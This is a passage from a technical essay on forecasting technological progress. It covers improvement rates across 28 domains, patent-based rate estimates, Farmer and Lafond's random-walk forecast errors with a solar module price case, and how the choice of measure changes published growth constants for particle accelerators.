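Magee and colleagues studied 28 domains, each a set of devices that perform one function using one body of scientific knowledge. This group is larger and more carefully built than Shiltsev's. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the series behind the rates in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* and added two domains, hybrid corn and permanent magnets. They give each rate as k, the slope of the logarithm of performance against time, so C = 1/k. The fits use only record-breaking values and, where a series is long enough, only data after 1976.

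| Domain | Performance measure | k per year | C (years) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 1.5 | 670-fold |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | resolution per second per dollar | 0.475 | 2.1 | 116-fold |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 0.363 | 2.8 | 38-fold |
| Genome sequencing | base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 3.4 | 19-fold |
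| Photolithography | area per hour, relative to fineness | 0.240 | 4.2 | 11-fold |
| Camera sensors | sensitivity | 0.156 | 6.4 | 4.8-fold |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 0.095 | 10.5 | 2.6-fold |
| Batteries | energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 14 | 2.0-fold |
| Combustion engines | power per kilogram | 0.057 | 18 | 1.8-fold |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 0.031 | 32 | 1.4-fold |

Measurement error can't explain this range. Batteries and optical communication each have 13 data points and fit a straight line closely. If each fit used all 13 points, the standard errors would be about 0.005 for batteries and 0.05 for optical communication, while their rates differ by 0.58. Each standard error is 7 or 8% of the rate. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* predicts that the noise in an estimated rate grows in proportion to the rate, as it does here. This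 proportionality is a reason to pool the logarithms of rates rather than the rates themselves.

The mean of the 28 rates is 0.23, or C = 4.3 years, but the only domain close to it is photolithography, at 0.24. Fifteen domains have rates of 0.156 or below, thirteen have rates of 0.24 or above, and none fall in between. The slow ones are mostly engines, energy technologies and transport, and average about 0.10 (C = 10 years). The fast ones are mostly computing, data storage, communication and imaging, and average 0.38 (C = 2.6 years). At the overall mean rate, performance would grow tenfold in a decade, but it grew between 1.4-fold and 4.8-fold per decade in the slow domains and at least 11-fold in the fast ones. With only 28 cases, the gap between the groups could be partly due to chance, but a forecaster who knows the kind of technology can already do better than by using the overall average.

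There is some evidence on why domains improve at different rates. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, more science and more inventive effort raise the rates in all domains, while the differences come from the number of interactions between components and from scaling, meaning how strongly performance responds when engineers absorb a new idea into the design. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) tests the effect of interactions on 27 domains and reports that they slow improvement. It counts unwanted side effects as interactions, along with links between components.

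### Estimating a rate from patents

Few technologies have a long record of performance, but many have thousands of patents. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, asked whether features of a domain's patents could explain its rate. They collected US patents issued since 1976 for each of the 28 domains and correlated ten patent measures with k.

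| Patent measure, averaged over the domain | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |
| Publication date of the patents it cites | 0.72 | 0.000017 |
| Age of the patents it cites | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Publication year of its own patents | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Number of patents in the domain | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.30 |

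The domains that improve fastest are those whose inventors build on recent work and whose patents other inventors soon build on. Domains with more patents, which Benson and Magee took as a sign of more research effort, did not improve significantly faster, and neither did domains with closer links to science. The correlation with publication year gives some support to Lienhard's claim that newer technologies improve faster, but publication year measures the age of a domain's patents, not when the technology began.

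Testing ten measures on 28 domains can produce chance findings, but the strongest result is far too strong to be due to chance. It also held up when Benson and Magee repeatedly split the domains at random into two sets of 14. They think that something else, such as the importance of a domain's inventions, raises both the citations and the rate of progress, rather than citations causing progress.

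Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found a more reliable predictor of a domain's rate, the centrality of the patents it cites. A patent is central if many chains of citation between other patents run through it. Older patents have had more time to become central, and citation habits change, so the researchers compared each patent's score with its score in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network, then ranked it among patents filed in the same year. They fitted a regression on a random half of the 30 domains, tested it on the other half, and repeated this many times. Centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in rates.

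The remaining 36% matters a great deal in a forecast. In Triulzi and Magee's table of observed and estimated rates, 21 of the 30 estimates are within a factor of two of the observed rate. The typical error is a factor of 1.9 (the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the rate). Guessing the group's geometric mean, about 0.15 per year, for every domain would give a typical error of a factor of 2.6, so using the patents improves the estimates moderately. In a domain that actually grows 12-fold per decade, an error of a factor of 1.9 in the rate would produce a forecast of either fourfold or 116-fold growth. For electronic computation, the estimated rate is 1.02 and the observed rate is 0.33, which correspond to 27,000-fold and 27-fold growth in ten years. These figures also somewhat understate the error to expect in other domains, because the final regression was fitted to the same 30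 domains.

Predictions based on patents can also change when firms patent differently. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, compared earlier patent-based predictions with yields in field tests, which had risen by between 1.2 and 2.4% a year. Patents filed before 2008 gave a prediction of 1.5%, within that range. Patents filed later gave a prediction that did not match, because firms changed how they patented corn from 2008 onwards. The pace at which corn was improving had not changed.

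### The rates of 1,757 domains

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the centrality method to 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of US patents. The estimated rates average 19% a year with a standard deviation of 26%. Their distribution is close to log-normal, with many slow domains and a long tail of fast ones. A log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has a median of about 11%, so half of all domains would have a C of nine years or more. The slowest domain MIT News reports is mechanical skin treatment for hair and wrinkles, at 2% a year, or C = 50 years.

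Domains with performance data overrepresent fast-improving technologies. Twelve of the 28 measured domains (43%) improve by more than 25% a year, compared with only 17% of the 1,757 domains with estimated rates. The true share may be even lower, because the estimates tend to be too high for slow domains. The estimate exceeds the observed rate in all six measured domains that improve by less than 6% a year, and in one it is four times as high.

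The fastest estimated rates are harder to trust. The regression was trained on slopes, so its estimates are slopes too, and the top estimate of 216% means C = 0.46 years, or nearly ninefold growth every year. The fastest rate in the training data is 65.1%, so the regression is extrapolating well beyond anything measured. Electronic computation is the only measured domain with an estimate above 65.1%, and that estimate is three times too high. According to MIT News, most of the domains with predicted rates above that of Moore's law depend on software and algorithms, where long performance records are rare, so existing data can't check the highest estimates.

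### A starting estimate for a new field

The group average is most useful when a field has only a few observations. In the table, observations are one year apart and scatter independently around the trend by about 20%, and τ is 0.17, the standard deviation of the 28 measured rates.

| Yearly observations | Standard error of k | Weight on the field's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 59% |
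| 5 | 0.063 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 98% |

Suppose a new technology shows k = 0.60 in its first three observations. Extending that rate for ten years gives 400-fold growth. Partial pooling with the group mean of 0.23 lowers k to 0.45 and the forecast to 89-fold. This corrects for the fact that very high early rates are often partly luck. By the tenth observation, the group mean has almost no influence on the estimate. If shocks accumulate from year to year instead of cancelling out, a field's own record becomes reliable more slowly and the group mean stays useful for longer.

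The average need not be the same for every field. A forecaster can replace m with the rate that a field's patents predict, or with the average for similar technologies, and then update it in the same way as data arrive. In *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) found that adding data on linked technologies improved forecasts of a technology's innovation rate by 20% on average, and by 28% when the forecaster also knew the linked technologies' future rates. They measured innovation rates from patenting, not performance, so the gain in forecasting a progress constant could differ.

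This assumes that the new field is exchangeable with the others, meaning that before seeing its data, the forecaster has no reason to expect it to improve faster or slower than they do. A new kind of electric motor is not exchangeable with all 28 domains, because its components and history both suggest a slow rate. The rates must also measure the same kind of thing. A series of record performances from a technology that has lasted for decades is weak evidence about an invention that may fail within five years, since failed technologies rarely leave a series long enough to be included in the group.

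Roodman and Bye report a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices. This corresponds to k = 2.56, four times the fastest of the 28 rates. On a logarithmic scale, it is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean of the 30 domains in Triulzi and Magee's data. If the AI figure were uncertain by a factor of 1.5, partial pooling with those domains would cut the estimated fall from 13-fold to about 5.4-fold a year, which is a large correction to base on a group that includes milling machines and corn.

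Ignoring other technologies would also be a mistake, because the AI series covers only the years since 2023, while most of the domain rates are averages over decades. Progress can be much faster in a short early period than it is later, as it was during the Tevatron's start-up. It would be fairer to compare AI prices with the first few years of other technologies, where records exist.

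## Trend line or random walk, and how far forecasts can be trusted

How soon a field's own record becomes a reliable guide depends on whether the effects of an unusual year last. If costs tend to bounce back after a sudden drop, the long-run trend is easy to see. If the drop lowers all later costs, the trend is much harder to measure. Farmer and Lafond assumed that shocks last, calculated how large forecast errors should then be, and checked the result against data on 53 technologies. Their study is the strongest case for extrapolation because they tested forecasts rather than how well a trend line fit past data, and predicted the size of the errors as well as the central estimate.

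### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

Both of the models they compare describe y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, so it is negative when costs fall. In the trend-line model,

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where eₜ is a random deviation that starts afresh each year. Anyone who fits an ordinary regression line to a logarithmic plot is assuming something like this. In the random walk with drift,

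yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

so each year's cost starts from last year's, moves by the drift and receives a shock nₜ. Applying the rule year after year gives

yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + ... + nₜ)

Both equations describe the same straight line if there is no noise, but their forecasts differ once noise is added. Suppose a glut pushes the price of a component 20% below its trend. Under the trend-line model, the best forecast for next year is a price back on the line, while under the random walk, the best forecast for every later year is 20% lower than it was before the glut.

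The models' forecast errors also differ. If the forecaster knows μ exactly, a trend-line forecast misses by a single deviation e, which is as large on average one year ahead as 20 years ahead. A random-walk forecast misses by the sum of all the shocks up to the forecast year, so its errors grow with the horizon. In practice nobody knows μ exactly, and a small error in the slope makes trend-line forecasts modestly worse at long horizons too. Take a technology with 34 yearly costs, whose yearly changes in y have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the trend-line model is true, the error in a forecast of y 17 years ahead has a standard deviation of 0.12, and the two-standard-deviation range for cost runs from 22% below the central forecast to 28% above it. If the random walk is true, the standard deviation is 0.76, and the range runs from about a fifth of the central forecast to nearly five times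 as much.

The usual statistical tests for whether shocks accumulate don't work well on series this short. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because on average it forecast more accurately than the trend lines Nagy and colleagues had fitted to similar data, especially at short horizons.

Real costs can contain both kinds of shock. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) examines the components of solar and wind costs in more than 60 countries. One component, the balance-of-system cost, covers everything needed to build a plant except the solar modules or the turbine. When a country's balance-of-system cost departs from the global average, it returns over about five to seven years. Differences between countries in the other components last longer.

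### A rate measured from two points

To estimate the drift of a random walk, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over a fit window. With m changes, which take m + 1 yearly values, the estimate is

μ̂ = [(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + ... + (yₘ − yₘ₋₁)] / m = (yₘ − y₀) / m

When successive changes are added together, every value between the first and last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The forecasting textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* describes the resulting forecast as a line through the first and last observations, extended into the future.

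Here are two invented cost histories with the same ends.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 100 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| Late drop | 100 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 61 |

The drift is −0.099 for both, so the random-walk forecast for year 6 is 55 either way. A regression line uses all six points. For the late drop, its slope is only −0.074 and it passes through 75 in year 5, well above the actual cost of 61. Its forecast for year 6 is 70, which implies that the cost will rise from 61 and reverse part of the drop.

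The middle years do affect the estimated volatility, K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes (unrelated to the growth rate k). K is below 0.01 for the steady decline and 0.19 for the late drop, so the two histories give the same central forecast with very different error bars.

Ignoring the middle years makes sense if shocks are permanent, since the final cost already includes all of them. But anything unusual about the first or last value directly affects the estimated rate. For example, pv magazine India's *China module market watches 2026 export rebate signals* (2025) gives a benchmark price of $0.088 per watt for Chinese solar module exports, while pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) gives $0.115 about six weeks later. Over a 12-year window, using the earlier price as the endpoint instead of the later one makes the drift more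 negative by 0.022 a year and lowers the starting point of every forecast by 23%.

### Why errors grow as τ + τ²/m

A forecast made τ years ahead starts from today's value and adds τ years of estimated drift. The true value will be today's value plus τ years of true drift plus all the shocks that arrive in the meantime. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + ... + nₜ₊τ)

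The bracket on the right contains the τ accumulated shocks. Each has variance K², so their sum has variance τK².

The other term comes from error in the estimated rate, μ̂. This estimate is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the rate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this term is τ²K²/m.

Future shocks are independent of the past ones that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add:

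variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the window. The typical error grows with the square root of τ at much shorter horizons, where the shocks dominate, and almost in proportion to τ at much longer ones, where the misestimated rate dominates. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Five yearly changes (m = 5) | 33 yearly changes (m = 33) |
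|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

With five changes and a 20-year horizon, error in the estimated rate accounts for 80% of the variance. With 33 changes it accounts for 38%, and the rest comes from future shocks, which more past data could not remove.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond divide each squared error by the estimated K² and multiply the expected value of the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for m = 5 but only 1.07 for m = 33. The errors then follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve when m is small.

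### Shocks that arrive over two years

The formula above leaves out autocorrelation, in which a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the next year. With Farmer and Lafond's value of 0.63 for θ, the lasting effect of a shock is 1.63 times its initial effect.

The variance of the error becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

If θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. It divides by 1 + θ² because the measured volatility K already includes the part of each shock that arrives late. The −2θ term corrects for the edges of the forecast period, since a shock in the final year has no time to carry over. At long horizons with plenty of data, θ = 0.63 makes the variance about 1.9 times as large as with θ = 0, and the typical error about 1.4 times as large.

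The correction widens the error bars but doesn't change the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond also tried to improve that forecast by using the previous year's shock, but this reduced its errors by only a few per cent, even one year ahead.

Some autocorrelation may come from how people record costs. A yearly figure is often an average over twelve months, and the economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a pure random walk this way gives successive changes a correlation of about 0.25, which corresponds to θ = 0.27.

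### The 6,391 hindcasts

Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, for which researchers had collected cost histories mainly according to what was available. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, petrol, US corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which left 53. This selection favours extrapolation, because a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would go on improving.

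For each possible past year, they then fitted the drift and volatility to the five yearly changes up to that year and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. Such a short window makes poor forecasts, but it allowed them to make 6,391. Removing the 20-year limit raised the number to 8,212 and hardly changed the results.

The table shows some of the 53. The last column follows from the length of each series.

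| Technology | Yearly values | Drift | Volatility K | Hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 28 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 105 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 450 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 370 |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 105 |
| US milk | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1,270 |
| Carbon black | 9 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 6 |

The drifts range from −0.84 for DNA sequencing to −0.01 for carbon black, a pigment and rubber filler. The corresponding progress constants, C, are 1.2 years and about 100 years.

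Technologies whose costs fall faster also tend to have more volatile costs. The line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|, where K is volatility and μ is drift, accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. Forecasts for the fastest-improving technologies therefore need the widest error bars. With 33 years of data and θ = 0.63, a technology on this line with a drift of −0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.47 in log cost ten years ahead, or a factor of 1.6 in cost. With a drift of −0.50, the standard deviation is 1.9, or a factor of 7. The faster technology should still improve far more over those ten years, about 150-fold compared with 2.7-fold.

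The 53 technologies are less varied than they might seem, since 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data ends around 1972 because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. Long series also produce far more hindcasts than short ones. Milk alone supplies a fifth of the hindcasts, and six technologies (milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules) supply 55%. Farmer and Lafond checked whether this affected their results by giving each technology equal weight, and by repeating the analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies. Neither changed the pattern of the errors much.

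### How well the error formula held up

The 6,391 hindcasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. For example, a forecast from 1980 to 1990 shares most of its future shocks with one from 1981 to 1991. To account for this overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated a random walk for each technology with the same length, drift and volatility as the real series. They hindcast both in the same way and repeated the simulation thousands of times. The spread of the simulated results shows how far the real errors could differ from the formula's predictions by chance.

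The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts. But with θ set to zero, the predicted squared errors were about half the observed ones, and the simulations clearly rejected that value. They also rejected θ = 0.25, with p-values between 0.1% and about 1%. At θ = 0.63 the p-values were between 16% and 21%, so the distribution of the errors was consistent with the model. This is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. But a single value had to match the errors at 20 horizons, and there was no guarantee that any would.

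As the window of past data grew from 4 changes to 16, forecast errors fell roughly as expected if each technology's drift and volatility stay constant. If rates changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. The comparison could include only technologies with long records, though, and fewer than a third of them had enough data for windows longer than 16.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but further ahead, costs tended to be somewhat higher than the central forecast. This could mean that exponential improvement tends to slow down, but the evidence is limited. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year hindcast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 hindcasts at that horizon.

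Farmer and Lafond pooled only the forecast errors, and they estimated the drift in each forecast from that technology's own recent past. Their test therefore supports using the errors of past forecasts across technologies to judge how far a new one might miss, but it doesn't support using transistors' rate of progress to forecast batteries.

Farmer and Lafond could not establish that the model is correctly specified. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, eight of the 53 estimates were at or near 1 or −1, a sign that something had gone wrong. The others averaged 0.27, which is what yearly averaging alone would produce and less than half of the 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors. They attributed the gap to short data series, which give poor estimates of θ. But the 0.63 may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Their data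 contain several clear breaks in trend, which affect the forecast errors. If the 0.63 is compensating for changing drifts, the error bars could still be about right on average but too wide for a technology with a steady rate and too narrow for one whose rate is about to change.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

A method with large errors can still be useful if the main alternative, asking experts, is worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They also thought that the ranges individual experts gave for solar costs looked narrow compared with their own, although the experts were forecasting the cost of electricity and Farmer and Lafond were forecasting the cost of modules.

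Meng and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2021, checking expert forecasts and extrapolations for six energy technologies against the costs that followed. Tsai and colleagues report that the extrapolations used both Moore's law and Wright's law. The extrapolations did better, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Experts seem to be more reliable when the question is about the technology itself. The same article describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much it had to be adapted for each customer, then derived cost forecasts from the ratings. For three energy technologies with known costs, 83 to 100% of the forecast range overlapped with what had happened.

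The choice of extrapolation method has mattered less so far. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on cumulative production and forecasts based on time usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Solar modules from 2013 to 2030

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules in 2030, 17 years ahead, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15.

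The central forecast is $0.15 per watt, in 2013 dollars. Over seventeen years, a change of −0.10 per year lowers the logarithm of the price by 1.70, which multiplies the price by e^(−1.70), or 0.18.

The error takes a few more steps:

- τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33 = 25.8
- the square bracket, with θ = 0.63, comes to 66.2
- dividing by 1 + θ² = 1.397 gives 47.4
- multiplying by K² = 0.0225 gives a variance of 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03

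For the price in 2030 to be no lower than in 2013, the error would have to cancel the expected fall of 1.70, which is 1.65 standard deviations. A normal distribution exceeds this about 5% of the time. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the standard deviation would be 0.76 and the chance 1.3%.

The chance of no progress in 17 years is as high as 5%, even though the price had fallen about 2,300-fold since 1956, because the price had been so volatile, especially in the early 2000s, when it strayed far from its trend. The range of two standard deviations runs from $0.02 to $1.18, a factor of about 60.

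Even so, a range like this lets us estimate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another, which we can't do with a single line. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and wasn't improving. The central forecasts cross in 2024. If the rival's cost never fluctuated, the formula gives solar a 72% chance of being cheaper in 2030.

### Module prices since the forecast

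Module prices have since fallen faster than the central forecast in most markets. There is no single official price to compare with the $0.82, so the table gives several. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) has to join three sources to cover the years since 1975, and from 2010 it uses prices for modules sold in Europe. The table's 2025 prices for Europe come from Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The price for October 2026 is from Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, and the US price is from *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026). The approximate conversion to 2013 dollars assumes general US inflation of 36% up to 2025 and 40% up to late 2026.

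| Modules | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars | Central forecast, 2013 dollars | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, December 2025 | $0.088 | $0.065 | $0.25 | −1.6 |
| Europe, high-efficiency, 2025 | $0.15 | $0.11 | $0.25 | −1.0 |
| Europe, bifacial, 2025 | $0.27 | $0.20 | $0.25 | −0.3 |
| Europe, cheapest type, October 2026 | $0.132 | $0.094 | $0.22 | −1.0 |
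| United States, December 2026 | over $0.40 | over $0.29 | $0.22 | +0.3 |

All five prices are within two standard deviations of the central forecast, and four are below it. The price of the cheapest European modules has fallen by about 15% a year since 2013, faster than the forecast 10%. Baumgärtner and Farmer find an average decline of 12% a year since 1990.

The observed prices fall within the error bars, but this isn't a demanding test, because the range of two standard deviations for 2026 runs from $0.04 to $1.25. The trend-line model does worse. If it were true of a series as volatile as solar's, a forecast 13 years ahead would have a standard deviation of about 0.12 on a logarithmic scale. The cheapest European modules are 0.86 below the central forecast on that scale, or about seven standard deviations.

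The choice of price matters nearly as much as the forecast. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, cost $0.27 in the agency's European average for 2025, but in the index that Touriño Jacobo reports, they cost less than half that and were the cheapest type. In the United States, where new import rules had just taken effect, modules cost about three times as much as the cheapest ones in Europe.

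Some of the fall in price also came from falling profits. According to Shaw (2026), in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*, Chinese manufacturers sold modules for $0.07 to $0.09 per watt in 2024 and 2025, below the cost of making them. Dardour and colleagues attribute the low prices to overcapacity, weak demand abroad and intense competition. A forecaster who used the December 2025 price to measure technical progress would have overestimated that progress.

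Prices rebounded from $0.088 to $0.115 in about six weeks, a change of 0.27 in the logarithm. That is nearly twice the standard deviation that Farmer and Lafond had estimated for a whole year. If the low prices came from a temporary glut, the rebound seems to fit the trend-line model, in which prices return to a line. Later movements do not settle whether prices follow a trend line or a random walk. Touriño Jacobo reports that European prices fell for two months before rising again in October 2026, and *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* reports that prices were climbing across major markets, even though factories could still make more modules than buyers wanted.

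The 5% outcome would require 2030 prices of at least $0.82 in 2013 dollars, or about $1.15 in 2026 dollars. To reach that level, the cheapest European modules would have to become nearly nine times as expensive in four years.

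## How the choice of measure, dates and cases sets the answer

Fitting a growth rate requires choosing what to measure, which years to include and which technologies to count. Farmer and Lafond's error bars are calculated for one set of choices, so they can't show how other choices would have changed the result. Particle accelerators are a good test because physicists have measured their progress in several ways. The published time constants (the time taken to grow by a factor of e) range from 2.6 to 5.6 years, equivalent to 46-fold and sixfold growth per decade.

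### Eight constants for accelerator energy

Most of these constants come from versions of the Livingston plot, which graphs accelerator energy against time and is named after the physicist M. S. Livingston. Lienhard's value of 2.6 years comes from Starr and Rudman's curve for 1930 to 1960. Shiltsev gives the same value in the conference paper posted in 2012. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, reports a ten-billion-fold rise in 60 years, which also gives 2.6 years. Shiltsev and Ekers both cite Livingston, which makes the agreement less impressive. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, draw a line that rises about 33-fold per decade, so C = 2.9 years.

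Other publications give much larger values. *High energy particle colliders* (2012) reports tenfold growth per decade until the early 1990s, and King's *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* reports tenfold growth every 13 years. In the text of the 2011 paper, Shiltsev gives 4.3 years for proton machines and 5.2 for electron machines. The paper's table labels the 5.2 figure "energy of accelerators", although it applies only to electron machines.

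| Source | What grows | C (years) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lienhard | particle energy, 1930–1960 | 2.6 | 46-fold |
| Shiltsev, conference paper | highest energy, over "many decades" | 2.6 | 46-fold |
| Ekers | operating energy, 60 years from 1930 | 2.6 | 46-fold |
| Palmer and Gallardo | equivalent beam energy, proton machines, from 1930 | 2.9 | 33-fold |
| *High energy particle colliders* | collision energy, until the early 1990s | 4.3 | 10-fold |
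| Shiltsev, 2011 | energy of proton machines | 4.3 | 10-fold |
| Shiltsev, 2011 | energy of electron machines | 5.2 | 7-fold |
| King | collision energy between the particles' constituents | 5.6 | 6-fold |

### Beam energy and collision energy

Early accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target. Much of the beam's energy then goes into carrying the debris forward, and only the rest can create new particles. For a proton beam whose energy E is far above the proton's rest energy, mc² (0.94 GeV, or 940 million electronvolts), the collision energy is about

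√(2 · mc² · E)

In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the collision energy is the sum of the two beam energies. According to *Hadron Colliders and Hadron Collider Physics Symposium* (2013), a 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) beam hitting a fixed target produces collisions of only about 50 GeV, while two such beams colliding head-on produce 2 TeV.

Measuring progress by the square root of beam energy, instead of beam energy itself, halves the growth rate. If beam energy grows as e^(t/C), its square root grows as e^(t/(2C)), so the progress constant doubles from C to 2C for the same machines in the same years.

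Physicists usually plot the equivalent beam energy to put colliders and older machines on one graph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) describes this as the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision with a stationary proton. It rises with the square of the collision energy, so two 1 TeV beams count as one beam of about 2,100 TeV, though no particle in the machine has more than 1 TeV.

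This difference in measure explains most of the disagreement. Halving King's 5.6 years gives 2.8, almost the same as Palmer and Gallardo's 2.9. Halving the proton value of 4.3 years in *High energy particle colliders* gives 2.2. Shiltsev's 5.2 is exactly twice his 2.6, as it would be if one paper used collision energy and the other equivalent beam energy. But neither paper specifies which energy it means, and the halved proton value is 2.2, not 2.6. If the 2011 values are collision energies, all eight constants fall between 2.2 and 2.9 years on the equivalent scale. The conversion then removes about two-thirds of the original spread on a logarithmic scale, but the remaining values still imply between 33-fold and 100-fold growth per decade.

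The conversion doesn't work for the earliest machines. Below the proton's rest energy, about half the beam energy is available for creating particles, so available energy and beam energy grow at the same rate. Suppose beam energy rose from 100,000 electronvolts in 1930, where Palmer and Gallardo's plot starts, to 100,000 times as much in 1960. The available energy would have grown with C = 2.7, close to the 2.6 for beam energy.

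Whether progress slowed depends on the measure. On the equivalent scale, accelerators improved at a fairly steady rate for 60 years. But in terms of the energy available for creating particles, C rose from about 2.7 years before 1960 to between 4.3 and 5.6 years in the age of colliders.

### Which machines, and in which years

*High energy particle colliders* and King both use collision energy, yet their constants are 4.3 and 5.6 years. Over 30 years, these give 1,000-fold and 200-fold growth. King divides the energy of proton colliders by about six, because protons are made of smaller particles and each collision between those particles involves only part of the total energy. But dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the growth rate, so the gap must come from the dates, the choice of machines or the way the line was drawn.

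Fitting one line to different types of machine can greatly change the estimated growth rate. King fits separate, parallel lines to electron and proton colliders, with proton colliders reaching a given total collision energy about 18 years earlier. Because the first colliders were electron machines, a single line through all colliders may start on the electron line and end on the higher proton line, making it steeper than either. On King's lines, an electron collider of 1965 would have 1.4 GeV and a proton collider of 1990 would have 2,900 GeV. A line joining these two points has C = 3.3, compared with 5.6 for each type.

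Even a single plot can give two values of C. In Palmer and Gallardo's plot, proton machines go from 10⁵ electronvolts in 1930 to 10¹⁵ in 1988, which is 53-fold growth per decade, or C = 2.5. The line they draw through the data has C = 2.9.

Such differences can change whether a machine appears to be on trend. Palmer and Gallardo expected the Large Hadron Collider, then due to open in 2005 at 14 TeV, to continue the trend almost exactly. King used the same date and energy but found that the collider had already fallen below the trend line, which reached 42 TeV by 2005. King also warned that some of the data choices were slightly arbitrary and that the details of Livingston plots vary between publications.

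### Changing the scale

The accelerator example follows a general rule. Multiplying a performance measure by a constant leaves C unchanged, while raising it to the power a divides C by a. Adding or subtracting a constant bends the line, as it did with Lienhard's temperatures. The choice of measure matters most when there is no natural unit, as with many scales for AI capability.

The best scale depends on what the technology is for, and physicists don't fully agree on that even for colliders. Palmer and Gallardo estimate an "effective physics energy" for proton colliders, which is proportional to collision energy to the power 0.6 times luminosity to the power 0.2. Between a 0.056 TeV collider and the 1.8 TeV Tevatron, collision energy rises 32-fold but physics energy only about eightfold, so C is about 1.7 times as long. Between the Tevatron and the planned Large Hadron Collider, physics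 energy rises slightly more than collision energy, because the planned luminosity was more than 100 times the Tevatron's.

The growth rate also depends on whether the measure accounts for cost. The equivalent energy of particle accelerators rose a trillion-fold between 1930 and 2005, while spending per machine rose from a few thousand dollars to a few billion. Palmer and Gallardo attribute half of the energy gain, on a logarithmic scale, to this spending. Energy per dollar therefore rose only a million-fold, and C, the time taken to grow by a factor of e, was 5.4 years instead of 2.7.

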